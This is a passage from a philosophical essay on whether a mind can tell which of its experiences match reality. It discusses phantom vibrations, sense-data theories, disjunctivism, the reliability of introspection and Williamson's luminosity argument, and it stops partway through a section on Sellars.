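# Can a mind tell which of its experiences correspond to reality?

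## What does it mean to say that all knowledge is internal?

The problem of the external world is how perception can give anyone knowledge of things outside their own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016), versions of it appear in Sextus Empiricus, Augustine, Montaigne and Descartes. These versions start from the observation that people learn about the world by having experiences, some of which are wrong.

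Most people who carry a phone have made a small error of this kind: they feel it vibrate, take it out, and find that nobody has called. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalent Hallucinations during Medical Internships*, asked 74 medical interns in Taiwan about these false vibrations at intervals during a year of hospital work. Before the internship, 78.1% had felt them. Three months in, on a schedule of about 87 hours a week, the figure was 95.9%, and two weeks after the year ended it was 50.0%. The interns were healthy, and the false vibrations had no significant correlation with their scores for anxiety or depression. Rates were lower in other groups. In *Phantom Vibration Syndrome and Problematic Smartphone Use Among University Students*, a survey of 553 students, 41.4% had felt phantom vibrations, most of them rarely. In *Phantom Phone Signals in youths*, 58.9% of Italian 10- to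 14-year-olds had felt or heard a signal from their phone when there was none. Surveys like these can count only the errors that people caught, because someone who felt a buzz and never found out that the phone had not moved would have no error to report.

Lin and colleagues classify the phantom phone vibration as a hallucination, while *Over-connected?*, an interview study of working adults in China, defines it as an "illusory perception". Philosophers usually distinguish the two. In an illusion, a real thing appears other than it is, while in a hallucination, a person seems to perceive something that isn't there. The buzz was an illusion if a fold of cloth moved against the leg and felt like a phone, and a hallucination if nothing moved. The person who felt it usually cannot tell which it was, and researchers cannot find out from a questionnaire.

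### Three readings

Such cases easily lead to the idea that all knowledge is internal, meaning that whatever reaches a mind reaches it as one of its own conscious states. A conscious state is an experience, image, memory or thought as it is present to the one who has it. The claim that all knowledge is internal can be read in at least three ways, and much of the trouble comes from switching between them.

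On the causal reading, whatever a person knows, they know by being in some state or other. This is close to trivial, since it is hard to imagine an alternative. (There is one in Aquinas, who held that the soul after death knows things by, so to speak, going out and digesting them. Nobody thinks that living people do this.)

The epistemic reading is much stronger. It holds that people know only their own states directly and have to infer the rest. Bertrand Russell took this view of tables. *The Fourth Way* quotes him as saying that the real table "must be an inference from what is immediately known".

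The claim can also be about the objects of awareness, meaning that we are only ever aware of our own states. Locke held in *Essay IV* that the mind's only immediate objects are its own ideas, and concluded that our knowledge concerns only them. Hume argued for something similar in *Of the academical or sceptical philosophy*. The table we see seems to shrink as we walk away from it, but the real table does not, so he reasoned that only an image of the table was present to the mind. Later philosophers used the name "sense data" for the inner items that, on such theories, we are aware of instead of the table. John Searle, on OUPblog, called this idea the "Bad Argument" and accused Descartes, Locke, Berkeley, Hume, Leibniz, Spinoza and Kant of falling for it.

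The causal reading entails neither of the others. Inferring either from it is a mistake related to one the Australian philosopher David Stove identified in 1985, when he ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world. *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (Franklin, 2002) describes the competition, which gave half the marks for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded the prize to his own entry, the argument that because we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our own forms of perception, we cannot know them as they are in themselves. He parodied it by arguing that because we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions of eating, we cannot eat them as they are in themselves. Alan Olding's shorter version is "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

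Franklin explains the fault with a pocket calculator. Someone punches in 2+2 and the display shows 4. A causal explanation of how the wiring produced that result has to include the fact that 2+2 is 4, because the designers arranged the wiring to follow arithmetic. The calculator's inner workings are how it gets the answer right, so it would be odd to treat them as an obstacle. The parallel is limited, though, because people who already knew arithmetic built the calculator and could test it. Franklin assumes that brains gather reliable information "for whatever reason", which a sceptic will not grant him. The calculator therefore shows that an inner state can match something outside it, but leaves open whether ours do. Franklin accepts that there is still a genuine problem about how we can see, given that we have eyes.

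To think about Paris, someone has to have a thought, but they are thinking about Paris, not about the thought. Perception may work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which people ordinarily perceive things by means of experiences, and the experiences become objects of perception only when a person stops to attend to them. If this is even possible, then the reading on which the objects of knowledge are internal does not follow from the causal reading.

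The epistemic reading doesn't follow either. Someone who comes home to a broken window and a missing television infers that there was a burglary. But someone who feels a buzz against their leg usually just comes to believe that their phone is ringing, without first reasoning that they are having a buzz-like sensation and that phones usually cause these. The sensation produces the belief without serving as a premise for it. The epistemic reading could still be true, because the person may be making an unconscious inference, and a belief formed without reasoning may still need support.

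The epistemic reading and the reading about objects are also independent of each other. A philosopher could consistently hold that we are aware only of inner items, but that beliefs about tables need no backing from beliefs about those items. Another could consistently hold that we see the table itself, but that we need a reason to think we are seeing and not hallucinating before we rely on the experience.

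### From internal knowledge to doubt

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes scepticism, in the philosophers' sense, as the conclusion of a paradoxical argument, meaning a valid argument that runs from plausible premises to something absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a premise or a step to reject, so it is useful to number the steps. The version below combines the material above with the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An experience is "veridical" if it presents things as they are.

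1. Whatever a person knows, they know by being in some conscious state.
2. So a person knows only their own conscious states directly, and must infer everything else from them.
3. Any of these states could be just as it is while the world was quite different from how it seems.
4. No feature of a state marks it as veridical.
5. Nobody is justified in believing what an experience presents unless they have a good reason to think the experience veridical.
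6. Nobody has such a reason, because any reason they could give would rest on further experiences of the same kind.
7. Therefore nobody is justified in believing anything about the world on the strength of experience, and nobody knows which of their states match it.

The opening premise is the causal reading, which we can accept. As we have seen, the claim about direct knowledge does not follow from it and needs its own argument. We can ask whether our own conscious states really are the only things we know directly, and whether we can be certain even of those. We can also ask whether the possibility of having the same experience in a different world, as in the stock examples of the dream and the deceiving demon, would prevent us from knowing the real world. The demand for a good reason depends on the answer, since some philosophers hold that a belief can be knowledge when a reliable process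 produced it, whatever reasons the believer can offer. Whether any feature of an experience marks it as real is partly a question for psychology. The claim that nobody has a good reason, because every check relies on more experience, depends on whether a mind can check its own accuracy at all.

The demand for a good reason and the claim that nobody has one are enough to yield the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about its own, shorter version of the argument. The earlier premises are meant to make those two believable. If we reach the world only through appearances that may mislead us, it seems fair to ask for some assurance before trusting them. So exposing the bad step from the causal reading to the epistemic one weakens the support for those two premises but does not refute the argument.

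The lecture notes *The Veil of Perception* give a popular form of the argument: to know whether a mental image resembles a thing, we would have to compare the two, but we only ever have the image, so we can never know "for sure" that they match. This conclusion is a good deal weaker than it sounds, because it only denies us certainty. A person is certain of something, in the strict sense, when they could not be mistaken about it. H. H. Price thought that when he looked at a tomato he could doubt a great deal, but not that a round red patch was present to his consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification*, critics reply that he was not entitled even to that. Knowledge, on most accounts, requires less than certainty. The belief has to be true and more than a lucky guess, and philosophers disagree about what else it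 needs. A justified belief is one that a person has good enough grounds to hold, and it may be false. For example, someone who feels a familiar buzz from a phone that usually buzzes only when it rings has a justified belief that it is ringing. If it isn't, they don't know that it is, but their belief is still reasonable.

Descartes set aside everything that could be doubted at all, and hardly anything survives that standard. In ordinary speech, people use "know" less strictly. In an example from the lecture notes, a person is asked whether they know that there is a desk in front of them, and they say of course. When the questioner brings up dreams and hallucinations, they retreat to saying they have a pretty good idea that there is one. Most people can accept doubt about the senses if it shows only that they should make this weaker claim. The numbered argument has a stronger conclusion, which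 is that the person doesn't have even a pretty good idea that the desk is there.

### One experience, or all of them

The word "experience" in that argument is ambiguous. A sceptic might mean that we have no good reason to think that any experience corresponds to reality, that experiences in general do, or that this particular one does. The local question is whether a particular experience corresponds to reality, for example whether the phone buzzed or only seemed to. The global question is whether experience as a whole matches a world.

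Hume kept the two apart. He listed the old examples of error, such as the oar that looks crooked in water and the double image that comes from pressing on one eye, and thought that they proved little. They show that we should not trust the senses without correction, and we have the means to correct them: we allow for the water, for the distance of the object, for the condition of the eye. The harder case came afterwards. Whether external objects produce our perceptions is a question of fact, he wrote, and experience settles questions of fact. But since the mind has nothing before it except perceptions, it can never observe a connection between a perception and an object. Experience has nothing to offer on this one. (Hume is relying here on the reading about objects, so whoever rejects that reading will want to reopen the point.)

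Nor do individual errors show that all experience is mistaken. To find out that the buzz was false, a person has to look at the screen and believe what they see. People discovered each phantom vibration in the surveys by trusting another experience. Many such discoveries are a good reason to be careful about buzzes, and perhaps about many other things, but a person who distrusted every experience equally could never have made them.

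This is why researchers can study the local question but not the global one. Psychologists use the term reality testing for judging whether a state corresponds to the world, and they can study how well people do it because in a laboratory the experimenter knows whether there was anything to perceive. They can also study calibration, the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who feels 80% sure, on a hundred occasions, that the phone has buzzed is well calibrated if it did buzz on about eighty of them. Nobody can run the corresponding test on experience as a whole, because anything used to check the answers would be another experience. But people can ask the local question without first answering the global one, and even someone who accepts the sceptic's whole argument still has to decide whether to reach for the phone.

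### Origin and truth

Judging whether something came from outside or from one's own mind differs from judging whether it is true. Psychologists call the judgement of origin reality monitoring. Lin and colleagues write that earlier research on how hallucinations arise points to imagery with an unusually strong influence on perception, together with deficient reality monitoring. They suggest that the interns, constantly alert for a call, came to expect one, and that this expectation produced the buzz. This is a hypothesis, because their questionnaires did not measure expectation or reality monitoring. If it is right, the interns were mistaken about the buzz's origin, attributing to the phone a sensation that their own minds had produced. They were also mistaken about the world, because the phone was not vibrating.

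The two mistakes need not go together. If a friend tells a traveller that the train leaves at nine when it leaves at ten, the traveller can remember correctly where the information came from and still be wrong about the train. Someone else might make up a departure time to fill a gap in a story, and a train might happen to leave at that hour.

Perception has similar cases. In an example from *The Veil of Perception*, one person holds ice for ten minutes and another holds a hot mug, and then both put their hands into the same bucket of lukewarm water. The first finds it warm and the second finds it cold. The water causes both sensations, so neither person has imagined anything, but their reports disagree. Hume likewise asked both whether external objects cause our perceptions and whether they resemble them, and a yes to the first question would not imply a yes to the second.

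The origin of an experience is still evidence of whether it corresponds to reality. A buzz that came from the phone is ordinarily more reliable than one a person imagined while waiting for it. How much more reliable depends on the source, and reality monitoring alone can't settle that. A traveller who correctly remembers that the time came from a friend still has to ask how reliable the friend is with timetables.

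## Are our own conscious states the only things we know directly?

The second step of the sceptical argument was that a person knows only their own conscious states directly. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, came close to making this true by definition. He called an idea "the object of thinking", and his examples include whiteness, motion, an elephant, an army and drunkenness. He thought it "past doubt" that people have such ideas in their minds. That is beyond doubt if he meant only that someone who thinks about an elephant has a thought. But the "object of thinking" could just as well be the elephant itself.

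Russell (1912) began his argument in *The Problems of Philosophy* with his table. It looks brown, but the parts that reflect the light look almost white, and different parts reflect it when he moves. No two people in the room see quite the same distribution of colours, and blue spectacles or artificial light would change the colours again. Russell saw no reason to count any one of these colours as the table's own, so, "to avoid favouritism", he denied that the table in itself has any particular colour. He treated its texture, shape and hardness the same way. The wood looks smooth to the naked eye and hilly under a microscope, and a stronger microscope would show something else. The rectangular top looks from almost everywhere as if it had two acute and two obtuse corners. How hard the table feels depends on how hard one presses.

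Russell concluded that we immediately experience only sense data, such as colours, sounds, smells and hardnesses, and never the table itself. He thought that sense data had the certainty that tables lack, because a person who sees a ghost really does have the sensations they seem to have, even if no ghost is there. Sense data are also private, so ten people at a dinner table have ten sets of them. One of his reasons for also believing in a physical tablecloth was that we want all ten people to be looking at the same one.

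Russell accepted that tables exist, and he rejected the argument that whatever we think of must be an idea in our minds. His case that we aren't directly aware of the table therefore depends on its changing appearance. That may show that a table has no single true colour, or that we often get its colour wrong, but it doesn't show that we are looking at something else. A town looks different from each of the hills around it, but the people on every hill are looking at the town. Russell needs a further principle to get from "the table looks white here" to "I am aware of something white, which is not the table".

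### The argument from illusion

The argument from illusion makes that principle explicit. The version below is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), using Hume's oar as the example.

1. A straight oar, half under water, looks bent.
2. When something looks bent to a person, there is something bent of which that person is aware.
3. The oar is not bent, so the person is aware of something else and not of the oar.
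4. The same account must apply to illusions and to accurate perceptions.
5. So a person who looks at a straight oar on dry land is not aware of the oar either.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which Howard Robinson, who defends sense data, named the Phenomenal Principle. H. H. Price thought it obvious that when a table appeared brown to him, he was acquainted with an actual instance of brownness. C. D. Broad gave a reason for the principle. He asked why a penny seen at an angle looks elliptical rather than some other shape. The presence of something elliptical before the mind would explain this, and Broad found it very hard to understand otherwise.

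Even if we grant the principle, the third line doesn't follow, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Craig French and Lee Walters. Someone can be aware of the oar and of something else at the same time, just as they can see both an oar and a duck. The argument needs the further assumption that awareness of the bent item prevents awareness of the oar, and it is not clear what would support that.

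Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, attacked the principle itself. He replied to Hume's argument about the shrinking table in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). A real table of constant size has to look smaller from further away, Reid argued, because it takes up a smaller angle of view, so the shrinking is just what we should expect if we are seeing the real table. J. L. Austin argued similarly in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) that a straight stick doesn't have to look straight in all circumstances. He also argued that someone who looks at a church camouflaged as a barn sees a church that looks like a barn, and that we don't need to posit an immaterial barn as well.

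For the oar, the answer to Broad's question is that light bends as it leaves the water and so reaches the eye much as it would from a bent oar in air. A camera would record the same bent look. Bill Brewer generalises this explanation. On his view, a piece of white chalk can look red under unusual lighting because it then has "visually relevant similarities" to a standard piece of red chalk. The explanation involves the chalk, the light and the visual system, and doesn't require anything that is actually red. A sense-datum theorist would need the same optics to explain why the sense datum is bent.

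Defenders of the principle can reply that it describes what having an experience is like, and that they never meant to derive it from the word "looks". But reflection on the oar does not seem to reveal a second, bent thing. Reid and Austin seem to have the stronger argument here.

These replies work because there is an actual oar that looks bent, but in a hallucination there is no such object. Austin doubted that hallucinations indistinguishable from perception ever happen, but the argument requires only that they be possible, and there is a fair reason to think they are. Seeing a table is the last stage of a causal chain that runs from the table through the eye to the brain. In principle, something else could set off the later stages without a table.

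### The argument from hallucination

1. A person who hallucinates a table is not aware of a table, because there is no table there.
2. A hallucination could be indistinguishable, for the person having it, from seeing a table.
3. Experiences that are indistinguishable in this way are of the same kind.
4. So the experience of a person who really sees a table is not an awareness of a table either.

This argument relies on its third step and does not need the Phenomenal Principle. Sense-datum theorists add the principle to conclude further that the person is aware of a table-like sense datum in both cases. This gives them the simplest available account of hallucination, on which the two experiences seem alike because the person is aware of the same sort of object in each.

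According to Aune (2008), in *Observational Knowledge*, the objection that did most to turn philosophers against sense data was perhaps that they hang a "sensuous curtain" between the mind and the world and make the world unknowable. This is a weak refutation, since a theory can be both unwelcome and true. Indirect realists, who hold that we perceive tables by being aware of sense data, also reply that we talk about things by using words, yet nobody objects that words form a veil between us and those things. A more serious difficulty is explaining how sense data fit into a physical world. If they depend on the mind, then having an experience brings an object into existence, and no known physical law covers that. Some defenders of sense data accept that the world is not wholly physical.

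### Experience as representation

The adverbial theory does without inner objects by treating the qualities as ways of experiencing. A person who seems to see something brown is "sensing brownly", much as someone who dances a waltz need not be related to an object called a waltz. Frank Jackson objected that this doesn't distinguish seeing a brown square and a green triangle from seeing a green square and a brown triangle, since in both cases the person senses brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly.

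Representational theorists, also called intentionalists, avoid this by holding that an experience has a content, which is the way it presents the world as being. Just as a weather report can describe rain that never fell, an experience can represent a white wall as yellow although nothing yellow is there. The person is aware of the wall but wrong about its colour. They see the wall rather than their experience of it, just as someone listening to the report hears about the weather rather than about sentences.

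Intentionalists usually accept that seeing a table and hallucinating one are experiences of the same kind, because both represent a table. They dispute the argument's conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two claims. It follows that the experience is not in its own nature an awareness of a table, since it could occur without one, but not that nobody becomes aware of a table by having it. That awareness requires the table to be there and the experience to be connected to it in the right way. Similarly, people can learn about the rain from a true forecast even though a false one may use the same words.

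Critics object that this leaves out what is special about perceiving. Beliefs also represent things, but believing that there is a table in the next room is very different from seeing it. David Armstrong and George Pitcher tried to treat perception as the acquiring of beliefs, but illusions can persist after a person's beliefs are corrected. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Some intentionalists take it as a basic fact that perceptual representation has a felt character. Others hold that experiences also have felt qualities that represent nothing. Intentionalists must also explain how hallucinating a churchyard differs from hallucinating a rubbish dump, given that neither exists. Mark Johnston suggests that the person is aware of a complex of qualities that nothing in front of them has.

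### Seeing and hallucinating as different states

Disjunctivists agree that a person may be unable to tell a hallucination from a perception by introspection, but unlike intentionalists, they deny that the two must therefore have the same nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) traces the view to J. M. Hinton, who asked what people report when they say "I seem to see a flash of light". He proposed that the statement is equivalent to "Either I see a flash of light or I am having that illusion". On this reading, the statement does not report a third kind of experience, just as saying that a knock at the door is either the postman or a neighbour does not report a third kind of visitor. Hinton considered the objection that nobody could mistake one state for the other unless the two shared some evident property, and replied that they might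 only seem to share one.

Paul Snowdon, who was sympathetic to the view, found a gap in Hinton's argument. A number is prime if and only if it is either 2 or an odd prime, yet prime numbers are a single kind of number. So even if Hinton's equivalence is right, the two cases it covers may still be of one kind. Hinton showed that ordinary talk about how things seem does not commit us to a common inner event, but he did not show that there is no such event.

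M. G. F. Martin has a positive reason for separating them. As a naive realist, he holds that when someone sees a table, the table itself is part of the experience, so that kind of experience could not occur without a table. He thinks experience seems this way to us when we reflect on it. Intentionalists say they can also explain why it seems this way, and Martin replies with an argument about imagination. To visualise an apple, he argues, is to imagine seeing one. If seeing an apple were only a matter of representing one, visualising it should leave open whether the imagined scene contains an apple, and he finds that it doesn't. Critics dispute both the premise about visualising and what introspection shows here. Visualising an apple probably can't settle such a fine question about the nature of seeing.

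The main objection to naive realism is that experiences with the same immediate causes must be of the same kind. If a scientist produced in someone's brain exactly the state that seeing a table produces, Robinson argues, the resulting experience would be of the same kind as seeing the table. Naive realists deny that this follows. A forger who steals a bank's plates can print a note with the same ink on the same paper, but the note isn't genuine, because being genuine depends on more than the printing. Similarly, they say, the table is not only a cause of the experience of seeing it but also a further condition for having that experience.

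But the objection also works in reverse. The genuine note is inked paper, just as the forged one is. Likewise, if brain activity alone is enough to produce a hallucination of a table, the same activity in someone who sees a table should produce that kind of experience too. And if that activity explains how things seem to the hallucinator, it apparently also explains how things seem to the person who sees, so the table would not be needed to explain it.

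Martin avoids the problem by denying that this sort of hallucination has any positive character. He says that what it is like consists only in the fact that introspection cannot distinguish it from seeing a table. Seeing a table trivially has that property too, but the property explains things only by way of what seeing a table is like, so the table keeps its role. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Susanna Siegel's counterexample is a dog that cannot think about its own experiences. The dog cannot know by introspection that it is not seeing a tomato, but it does not follow that it is hallucinating one. Martin replies that he means what introspection as such could reveal, whatever the creature's abilities, just as we may call something invisible without having anyone's eyesight in mind. This may answer Siegel's objection, but it deals less well with Johnston's point that a person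 could learn something positive from a hallucination, namely what red looks like.

William Fish even allows that a hallucination may have no felt character, provided it affects belief and behaviour as seeing would have. Tyler Burge, by contrast, argues that denying that seeing and hallucinating share any common state is incompatible with the methods of vision science. The intentionalists have the more natural account, at least of hallucination. A disjunctivist can concede a good deal of this, because seeing can be a special state and still share something with hallucinating.

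### McDowell and the sceptic

John McDowell's disjunctivism is mainly about what an experience entitles a person to believe. He wanted to resist the argument that a person who sees a table has no better grounds for believing in it than a person who has a perfect hallucination of one. According to this argument, the two experiences are indistinguishable from within, so any difference between them lies outside the person's point of view and can't affect their grounds for belief.

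McDowell denies the first inference. He holds that when it appears to someone that there is a table, either this is a mere appearance or they see that there is a table. In the second case the fact is within their point of view, and they have better grounds for believing there is a table than in the first. He calls the opposing picture the "highest common factor" conception, because it grants someone who sees a table only the grounds that someone hallucinating one would also have.

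According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can reject the argument without accepting his view of appearances. Some philosophers, such as reliabilists, allow that matters outside a person's point of view affect whether their beliefs are justified. Timothy Williamson holds that seeing that there is a table is a mental state of knowing, which a person can be in only if there is a table, though the appearance of a table may be the same whether or not there is one.

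Crispin Wright objects that McDowell has answered the wrong sceptic. The traditional sceptic can grant that a person may be perceiving the table directly, and still ask what entitles that person to think so rather than suspend judgement. McDowell accepts that he has no proof from premises the sceptic would allow. He claims to have removed one assumption behind the sceptical argument, that our grounds for belief can never be better than a hallucinator's. If his view of appearances is right, he seems to have done that, but Wright's question is still unanswered.

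The same question arises for anyone who thinks we know the world directly. Aune describes a man on a remote lake in Maine who hears a cry and says it is a loon. He has to know what a loon is and how it sounds, but he need not use this knowledge as premises, and we would ordinarily say he knows there is a loon. So some knowledge that does not rest on inference seems to be about birds, and neither of the two arguments gives us good reason to say it must really be about sense data. But Aune also imagines scientific maniacs broadcasting fake loon calls over northern lakes with powerful amplifiers. If the man were on one of those lakes, the cry could sound the same to him, and he would be just as ready to say "loon".

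A perfect hallucination, unlike the fake call, leaves the person aware of nothing outside them, but it puts them in the same difficulty. Suppose Martin is right, and one person sees a table while another has a matching hallucination. The first is directly aware of a table and the second is not, but neither can tell by introspection which situation they are in. Disjunctivists accept this. If seeing and hallucinating are different conscious states, as they hold, then the second person is also mistaken about which conscious state they are in.

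## Can we be certain even of our own conscious states?

Descartes seems to have thought that nobody could make that sort of mistake. In the *Meditations* (1641) he supposes that he is asleep, so that he is not really seeing light, hearing a noise or feeling heat. "Yet I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed," he writes, and this, he adds, cannot be false. *Content and Self-Knowledge*, by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, divides the doctrine that later philosophers took from Descartes into two claims. Self-knowledge is infallible, so a person cannot have a false belief about their own present mental states. It is also exhaustive, so a person cannot be in such a state without knowing it. (Scholars dispute how far Descartes himself held this. He wrote elsewhere that the people whom passions agitate most strongly are not the ones who know them best.)

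Pain makes both claims attractive. A tomato can look red without being red, and it can be red in the dark, when it doesn't look like anything. Neither seems possible with pain. A doctor may tell someone in agony that nothing is wrong with their leg, but not that they aren't in agony, and it is hard to make sense of an agony that nobody feels. Boghossian thinks that part of being a pain is registering with a person as pain, and he allows that both claims may be true of sensations. He rejects them for thoughts and desires, because people deceive themselves about what they want and have thoughts they are unaware of.

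### Mistakes about present experience

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people often misjudge basic features of their present experience, even when they are calm and trying hard. His best example is vision. He asks people how much of the desk in front of them they experience clearly at any one moment. Most say a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot, with sharp shapes, colours and textures. But the eye picks up fine detail only in a central region of one or two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Daniel Dennett suggested checking this with a playing card. Someone stares at a point straight ahead and slowly brings an unseen card in from the side. The card has to come almost to the centre before they can tell whether it is a jack, queen or king.

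The card shows what people can make out, which may differ from what their experience is like. The brain might fill in the rest of the desk from memory and expectation, so that the experience is sharp even where the eye is not. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to let their eyes wander over a book cover while they think about the parts they are not looking at. Most people he has spoken to are surprised to conclude that the clarity falls off within a few degrees of where they are looking, and that they were wrong before. He suspects that they made the original mistake because people who wonder whether the stapler is clear look at it. They find it clear, find the pen clear in the same way, and conclude that both were clear all along.

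This evidence is informal. Schwitzgebel doesn't count his subjects, and he worries that he may have browbeaten some of them. But his argument doesn't depend on his being right about vision. The same people attended to their experience both times and gave incompatible answers, so introspection failed them at least once, whichever answer was mistaken.

Mental images raise a similar problem. Someone who pictures the Taj Mahal may report an image in which every arch and spire is sharp at once. Schwitzgebel thinks such a report could be sincere but mistaken, and the desk example suggests that the person may be supplying each arch only when they ask themselves about it. People also disagree about whether thinking involves anything in experience beyond images and feelings. After spending a week on this and related questions at a seminar in 2002, 17 professional philosophers of mind said that it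 does and 8 said that it doesn't. Unless their minds differ enormously, either about a third or about two thirds of them were wrong about their own experience.

In Schwitzgebel's example from emotion, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find any, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. This is weaker evidence than the desk example, because his face may show anger that he isn't feeling at the time, in which case he is right about his experience. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such case.

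Defenders of introspection often reply that people know perfectly well what their experience is like and only have trouble describing it, as someone might know exactly what shade of orange their car is but be unable to name it. Schwitzgebel answers that when he asks himself whether, say, an emotion has a location in his body, the feeling itself is unclear to him, and better vocabulary would not help. The reply is somewhat plausible for the seminar, where people may have meant different things by "thinking", and Schwitzgebel himself treats part of the disagreement, among the eight who said no, as verbal. It is least plausible for the desk, because "clear" is an ordinary word and the people who change their minds say that the clear area is much smaller than they had thought, not that they had described it badly.

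Alternatively, the experience may have changed when people attended to it differently, so that both of their answers were correct. But then they were wrong to say that they had been mistaken, and they had failed to notice a large change in their own experience over a few minutes. On this account, people can judge their experience correctly at each moment and still not learn most of what they hoped to learn from introspection.

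Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be wrong about a severe pain, or about the colour experience of looking straight at something bright red. Judgments about milder pains are less certain, since people confuse them with itches and tingles, and can't always tell the dentist which tooth hurts. He also grants that "I am thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it. But "I am speaking" is also guaranteed to be true when said aloud, and saying it requires no insight into oneself.

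People accept absurd things in dreams, for instance that a seal is their sister. Schwitzgebel suggests that Descartes's dreamer could be equally confused in judging that they seem to see red, and have no experience of red at all. This is only a possibility, but it is hard to see why anyone would rule it out unless they already believed that such judgements are infallible.

### The cold morning

Timothy Williamson argues that a person who feels cold cannot always find out that they do by paying attention. Someone who has given up infallibility could still disagree. In *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), he describes a constant temptation to postulate a realm in which nothing is hidden from us, and says Descartes thought his own mind was one. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he calls a condition "luminous" if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, by which he means that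 they will know it if they do everything they can to find out. He argues that only trivial conditions could be luminous, such as one that everybody is always in.

His main example, as *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) describes it, is a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She concentrates all morning on whether she feels cold. We divide the morning into milliseconds, from t₀ at dawn to tₙ at noon, which makes 21.6 million steps if the morning lasts six hours. Her sensations change so gradually that she notices no difference between one millisecond and the next. Four claims follow, in which tᵢ is any of these times before noon and tᵢ₊₁ is the time one millisecond later.

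1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, then she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.
3. She feels cold at t₀.
4. She does not feel cold at tₙ.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at t₀, so by luminosity she knows at t₀ that she does, and by the margin for error she feels cold at t₁. By luminosity she then knows this at t₁, and so feels cold at t₂. Repeating this reasoning n times, we conclude that she feels cold at tₙ, which is noon. But she feels hot at noon. The claims about dawn and noon describe the case, so we have to give up either luminosity or the margin for error, and Williamson gives up luminosity.

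The argument for the margin for error is that knowledge can't depend on luck. In an example of Srinivasan's, someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but what they see is a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. They don't know that it is raining, because if the rain had just stopped, they would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Under this requirement, which philosophers call safety, a belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have held it falsely. In the last millisecond in which the woman feels cold, her belief that she feels cold is true. A millisecond later she feels almost exactly the same and is almost as ready to believe that she feels cold, but the belief would be false. Her true belief is too close to an error to be knowledge, so at that last moment she feels cold without knowing it.

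Some critics say the margin for error seems plausible only because "cold" is vague. It resembles the premise that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, which leads by small steps to an absurd conclusion. But we can remove the vagueness by stipulating that a person feels cold when they have at least 100 units of some sensation, and the woman would still have trouble knowing that she was cold when she had exactly 100.

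Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008) has a better objection. Safety excludes only false beliefs in similar situations. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she has no false belief, and the margin for error doesn't follow. We could also assume that whenever she believes it at one millisecond she believes it at the next, but then she would still believe it at noon. Srinivasan replies that we need only a weaker assumption. Even if the woman's belief stops on time, she could easily have kept it for another millisecond, because people tend to believe the same things in nearly identical circumstances. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999.

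This answer works only if the belief could outlast the feeling. Many defenders of luminosity hold that it couldn't, at least in someone who is reflecting as carefully as possible, because feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are connected by nature. Williamson answers them with a second version of his argument, based on degrees of confidence. As the woman warms up, her confidence that she feels cold falls gradually. If she is just confident enough at tᵢ to count as believing it, then at tᵢ₊₁, when she no longer feels cold, she is still almost as confident. Her belief at tᵢ therefore consisted largely of misplaced confidence. Berker replies that if her confidence falls exactly in step with the feeling, she is as reliable as anyone could be.

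Srinivasan tests this with the example of someone looking at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She is 70% confident that the front row consists of barns and 69% confident that the back row does. If belief requires 70% confidence, she has only true beliefs about the rows, but it seems odd to say she knows that the front row is barns. The example is persuasive about barns, which exist whatever she believes about them. It may not carry over to feeling cold if that feeling partly consists in believing that one feels cold, and Srinivasan accepts that a defender of luminosity could make this reply. But she objects that philosophers usually adopt this view of feelings to save luminosity, so it can hardly count as evidence for luminosity.

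Others have tried to limit the argument's scope. Reed (2006), in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless*, defends a weaker kind of luminosity that he thinks the argument does not undermine. According to De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, the argument may show that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it, but it does not extend straightforwardly to belief.

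Even if Williamson is right, the woman feels cold without knowing it only near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. His argument is compatible with her knowing that she feels cold at dawn, when she is freezing, and it doesn't require her to believe anything false near the boundary. It challenges the claim that we know all our conscious states, whereas Schwitzgebel's examples mainly challenge the claim that our beliefs about them are never wrong.

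### Sensation and justification

Even if people never misjudged a pain or a patch of red, having the sensation would not be enough to justify a belief, according to Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars rejected the idea, which he called the Myth of the Given, that some knowledge comes with experience itself, presupposes no other knowledge, and supports everything else we know about the world. He confronted sense-datum theorists with three claims, any two of which rule out the third.

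- Anyone who senses a red sense datum thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense things.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, or that it is of any other kind.

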